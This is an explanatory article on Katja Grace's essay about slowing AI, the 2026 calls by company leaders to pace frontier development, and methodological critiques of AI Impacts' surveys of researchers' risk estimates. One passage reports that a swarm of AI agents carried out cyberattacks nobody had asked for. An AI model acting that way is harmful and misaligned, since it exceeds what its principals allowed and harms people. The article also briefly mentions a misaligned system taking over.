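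Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, objected that computing power can keep accumulating while developers hold back. When they resume, they can use all of it at once, so AI abilities might jump instead of climbing gradually. That would make it easier for a misaligned system to take over. Grace had listed a similar argument in the essay, that building AI systems as soon as they become possible probably makes progress smoother and safer. She didn't try to refute it, and thought such considerations "could basically all go either way". One tactic on her list, limiting the production and sale of computing power, would reduce the stockpile, but it would not stop people from finding more efficient algorithms.

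Some opponents think delaying AI would mean forgoing enormous benefits. They compare it to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have held back most later technologies too. Grace thinks narrower systems, such as those for medical research, could provide much of the benefit without the general systems that worry her, though she acknowledges that others disagree.

The essay drew 551 points and 182 comments on LessWrong. RobertM (2023), in *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, listed it ninth by votes among 339 nominated posts, and Grace's list of objections to the case for AI risk twelfth. One reviewer there, who had read a draft, called the essay one of the most important posts of 2022 and guessed that it had been very influential, because many people had begun trying to slow AI around the time it came out.

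But the same reviewer feared that campaigns for a slowdown were damaging honest reasoning. The arguments that won support were often about lost jobs, copyright or disinformation, and similar complaints would count against many technologies that the reviewer considers good. The essay is open to this criticism. One of Grace's examples of successful coordination is political correctness, in which people enforce a norm partly because they fear punishment if they don't. She notes that such a norm could persist even if very few people agreed with the reasons for it. It would therefore slow AI just as effectively if the case for slowing AI were wrong.

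### Calls for a slowdown in 2026

The idea soon spread beyond forums. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause on large AI training runs. A host of Hear This Idea said the essay had "preempted" the letter, which means that it came first but not necessarily that it inspired the letter.

By 2026 people inside the leading companies were asking for something similar. In July, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The same month, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies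 had shared safety standards.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models (Amodei, 2026). Other heads of large AI companies joined the call (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Amodei says he changed his mind because, in 2026, AI had begun to speed up AI research and a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

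Amodei still thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Grace had written in 2022 that if people can only slow AI by a limited amount, it might be better to do so later. Amodei's argument is strongest if the extra time is mainly for safety research. Grace also wanted time for politics and public opinion to change, and those changes didn't have to wait for better models.

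In the essay, Grace guessed, without much evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs would produce "a decent slow-down". Events since September suggest that this would not be enough. Anthropic committed on its own to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but Amodei's proposed limits on the speed of progress depend on other companies, and some of the limits also depend on government support. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei rejecting a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

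Grace has also become firmer. In April, she returned to the difference between racing and having good reason to race in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026). She compared AI companies to cities hauling wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that its enemies will get the treasure first, though nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

In November, Grace (2026) wrote in *Live disagreements with people around me* that stopping dangerous AI soon is far more important than making sure society doesn't stop AI too much. In 2022 she was undecided about whether to slow AI at all. She also thinks there is little risk that a halt would last for an extremely long time, and compares people who fear this to someone on fire who refuses to be put out in case they can never get warm again. The comparison will persuade readers who think the danger is already here. Amodei, who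 believes it is possible to build AI safely, would presumably disagree with them.

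## Does the advocacy affect the surveys?

Critics have challenged the survey in Scientific American, in a rival study from University College London and on the Effective Altruism Forum. They objected to its questions, its funders, its response rate and AI Impacts' focus on existential risk. None of them cited the slowdown essay.

The essay and the views behind it could still matter. An author who wants AI to slow down might write questions that invite alarming answers. Researchers who know the author's views might be more or less willing to take part. Some campaigners who share those views have exaggerated the results. There is much weaker evidence that Grace's views distorted the questions or the sample.

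### Questions and funders

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American in 2024 that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some questions require respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher expects. He thought almost any answers to these could support alarming conclusions.

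This fits some questions better than others. The question about the long-run effects of HLMI makes that assumption, but it lists both good and bad outcomes, and most respondents thought the good ones more likely. The three extinction questions don't assume HLMI, yet their median answers were still 5% or 10%. They ask only about catastrophe, but respondents were free to answer 0%.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that the scenarios leave the AI's abilities and arrival date unclear, and that talk of extinction distracts from more urgent problems. The scenarios are vague, and AI Impacts acknowledges that it doesn't know exactly which bad outcomes respondents have in mind. The complaint about distraction applies more to the news coverage than to the questionnaire, which also covers misinformation,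 inequality and biased AI systems. Half of respondents were asked about everyday risks like these before the survey mentioned extinction.

Grace replied in the same article that at least one survey should show whether most AI researchers believe existential risk is a concern. She added that the different concerns "all add together as an emphasis to be careful". Her first point is a good reason to ask the questions. Her second treats the answers as an argument for caution, and so moves a small step from measuring opinion towards the case she makes in the essay.

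The essay itself can't have influenced most of the wording. Nearly all the questions date from 2016, and two of the three extinction questions were in the 2022 round, which closed four months before the essay came out. The question about the pace of progress was new in 2023, and neither faster nor slower progress got a majority.

A bigger problem may be that people are bad at expressing small probabilities. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI were almost a million times lower when they first saw example odds, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning. AI Impacts replies that someone who believed in a one-in-a-million chance and wanted a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is a good argument against reading 5% as almost nothing, but someone who enters 5% might still believe 2%. Joshua Blake, commenting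 on the forum under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), guessed that some people write 5% to mean "small chance, don't know". Blake thought the survey was well done, but took its median as an upper limit on what researchers believe.

Other critics have focused on funding. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research, according to Grace and colleagues. Scientific American also lists Effective Altruism Funds among AI Impacts' backers. Some researchers suspected that the effective altruism movement had influenced the extinction questions. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher and journalist who studies the movement, said that more and more people were reconsidering whether it should set the agenda for AI regulation.

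Grace told the magazine that she could "probably denounce EA or something". On the question of bias, she said that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI risk. She also said that AI Impacts was "more all over the place than people think" in its beliefs, and that she didn't know all her colleagues' views on existential risk. The counterarguments piece counts in her favor, but her later essay on slowing AI is also relevant to judging how balanced she is. Her remark about colleagues is out of date, since she is now the only researcher there.

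In the FAQ, Grace says that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please funders. Much of the money goes to respondents, to raise the response rate, and she thinks it would be weird to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and end up obliged to create it. This makes deliberate distortion unlikely, but funders can still affect which surveys exist. The money may be easy to find because the funders already agree with AI Impacts about which questions matter.

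The team also publicly registered its plans for the 2023 survey and analysis, got approval from an ethics committee at the University of Bonn and released the anonymized data. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published both the 2016 survey and the later paper after peer review. These steps make it harder to choose the most alarming analysis after seeing the data, but they can't correct for any bias from people not responding.

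### Who responds

Non-response can be item non-response, where people skip questions or quit partway through, or unit non-response, where they don't take the survey at all.

In 2023, about 95% of those who started the survey reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. AI Impacts calculated that the median answer to the extinction question would still be 5% if the least worried 5% had quit and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the question. Dropout is a bigger concern for 2022, when 27% of respondents didn't finish. But the medians on the extinction questions were the same in both years, so the people who quit in 2022 probably didn't distort them much.

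Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey but answered no questions. Even if all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, including them would lower the share who put it at 5% or above only from 58% to 49%.

Unit non-response is harder to assess because nobody knows what the people who ignored the invitation think. The invitation didn't mention risk, but it did include some of the authors' names and affiliations and links to earlier surveys. In 2022 Grace tried different combinations of logos, including those of AI Impacts and MIRI, and all got response rates of 8–9% before reminders. She cautions that this was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation too. Even with similar response rates, different people may have responded, since a MIRI logo could attract worried researchers and put off an equal number of skeptics.

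The best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken the survey because they feared AI, and their median on the extinction questions was also 5%. Only 10.3% of all respondents had given the subject "a great deal" of thought. So the 5% figure can't be the result of worried people being more eager to respond, though skeptics could still have declined to take the survey. The same evidence shows that respondents can answer 5% without having thought much about the subject. Paul Christiano, defending the survey on the forum, considered this a much larger complication than the response rate.

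A few people seem to decline the survey because of what they think the research will lead to. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part, and 12 out of tens of thousands did. Two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, namely advocacy for slowing AI and attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". This is the most direct sign that slowdown advocacy may reduce participation in the survey, although it doesn't refer to Grace's essay in particular.

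Twelve answers are weak evidence of how common this is. Even in a random sample, 2 out of 12 would be compatible with a true share from about 2% to 48%, and this sample wasn't random, because the 12 people chose to reply. Grace suggests that opinions might explain about 10% of non-response, and probably less. If that 10% of non-respondents would all have answered below 5%, and everyone else resembled the respondents, the 58% would fall to about 53%.

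Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored an invitation to take the survey because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected respondents would tend to be junior. She was partly right, since people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average. But Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on estimates of extremely bad outcomes. Women were also underrepresented and gave less extreme forecasts, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers. People in Asia were underrepresented too, and respondents who had studied there gave higher estimates of extinction risk, so this gap probably lowered the survey's estimates of that risk. Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics, which a better response rate wouldn't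 fix.

The median risk estimate was 5%, so at least half of the respondents put the risk at 5% or more. With a 15% response rate, this proves only that about 7.5% of the researchers invited hold that view. The true share is almost certainly higher. For it to be 7.5%, every researcher who saw at least a 5% risk must have responded, but only 8% of the others, even though the invitation didn't mention risk.

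Milder bias is much more plausible. A forum commenter called lilly noted that leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60%, and suggested inviting fewer people and paying them $100 each. Grace replied that she had tried $100 the year before and "if anything it lowered the response rate". Christiano thought it implausible that worried researchers were even twice as likely to respond as the rest, since the largest gaps in response rate between demographic groups were about 1.5 to 1. He co-founded AI Impacts, so he is not a neutral judge, but readers can check the arithmetic. If worried researchers were 1.5 times as likely to respond, the 58% among respondents would correspond to about 48% of everyone invited, and if they were three times as likely, to about 32%. So modest bias could push the true median just below 5%, but this level of concern would be rare only if the bias were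 very large.

Surveys of volunteers can be much less representative. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, cautions that people who nominate themselves for surveys may be unusually worried. Kestin and Soares put an adapted version of AI Impacts' extinction question to the audience of a Harvard event on the subject. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% in AI Impacts' survey. The two groups differed in other ways too, but AI Impacts' respondents clearly don't resemble people who chose to attend an event about extinction.

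Grace published the essay between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so comparing them provides a rough check on whether it changed who takes part. If it had attracted worried researchers or driven away relaxed ones, the 2023 answers should have been more pessimistic. Instead, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. AI Impacts invited people from more venues in 2023, but those from the original two gave similar answers to the rest. The many other developments in AI between the surveys could have masked a small effect, and the comparison can't detect a bias present since 2016.

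### What other surveys found

The UCL study is the largest challenge to AI Impacts' picture of expert opinion. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 researchers in mid-2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). Existential risk made up only 3.4% of answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation.

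This is consistent with a median probability of 5%, because people can take dangers seriously besides the one that worries them most. The answers were also divided among many worries, and 3.4% is about a third of the share that the most common answer received.

The team counted worries about "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) as separate categories. One answer could go into as many as three categories, so adding the percentages could count the same answer more than once. But AI Impacts' extinction questions include severe disempowerment, so the 3.4% covers a narrower set of outcomes. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation cautioned that the figure "doesn't tell the full story".

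AI Impacts' FAQ compares its own 15% response rate with 4% for the UCL survey. O’Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. The difference comes from whom each side counts:

| | AI Impacts, 2023 | UCL, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | 18,459 (working addresses) | 99,516 |
| Started | 2,778 (15%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished | 2,650 (14%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Kept for analysis | 2,778 (15%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |
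| Payment | $50 | None |

AI Impacts did better on every count, though its lead is smaller than its own comparison suggests when measured by how many people started the surveys. It also paid respondents and sent more reminders. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that the people who wanted to answer their questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly.

The UCL team describes AI Impacts as "an organisation with a focus on existential risk" and argues that its framing makes its findings less valuable. They think asking for probabilities hides how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are. The description is fair, but the UCL team has views about policy too. In the same paper, they urge policymakers to work on present risks "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Grace at least put her main policy argument in a separate essay. Both teams chose questions that suit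 their concerns, and readers learn more from the two surveys together than from either one alone.

Two older surveys bear more directly on the 5% figure, and Grace and colleagues report both. In 2019, another team polled researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and about 20% took part. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, lower than in any of AI Impacts' rounds. Two members of that team had worked with Grace on the 2016 survey, so hostility to AI Impacts probably doesn't explain the lower figure. In a 2022 poll of language researchers, 36% of respondents thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Only 327 of about 6,300 people answered. These results cast doubt on the exact figure of 5% but support the finding that a sizable minority of researchers take the danger seriously.

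### How campaigners quote the results

The physicist Max Tegmark leads the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter of March 2023. The next month, Tegmark (2023) wrote in the Time article *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* that "half of AI researchers" saw a risk of 10% or more that AI would drive humanity extinct. He links to AI Impacts' 2022 survey for the claim and compares the situation to half of all astronomers giving an asteroid the same odds of wiping out humanity.

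Tegmark made a claim about half of the whole field, but the survey had found this only about its respondents, who were 17% of those contacted. Of these respondents, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance on the question about the long-run effects of HLMI, and half did on the question about losing control of AI. Tegmark also mentioned only extinction, although the survey's wording covers other terrible outcomes. AI Impacts says in its FAQ that this simplification can mislead, because there is some evidence that respondents put little of the probability on literal extinction.

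The mistake spread beyond one article. Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, found similar claims by the technology critic Tristan Harris and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Harari had written of "over 700" academics, but only 162 people received and answered the question about losing control. Sundin then erred in the other direction by dividing 162 by the 4,271 people contacted and calling the result a 4% response rate. AI Impacts had shown that question to a random subset of respondents, so the others hadn't refused to answer it. The sample of 162 has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, but the random assignment didn't bias it.

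In her own Time article a month later, Grace avoided Tegmark's error by giving the number of researchers behind the figure. But in her FAQ she does generalize from respondents to the whole field, inferring that the median view "across the population" puts the risk at 5% or more. She defends that inference with evidence about non-response, which Tegmark didn't give his readers. Tegmark was also familiar with the project, as Grace and her colleagues thank him, along with dozens of others, for help with the research.

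On the forum, lilly, a skeptic, admitted having cited this kind of result and acknowledged that it "may serve a useful rhetorical function", but argued against making a habit of it. Christiano replied that it is dishonest to cite work one doesn't regard as evidence.

Grace says in the FAQ that the survey is useful mainly because people often assume that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. The survey disproves that assumption even in the worst case, since 7.5% of those invited is almost 1,400 researchers. Tegmark's asteroid comparison requires much stronger evidence. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but Dietterich doubts that most people who answer these surveys "are performing a careful risk analysis".
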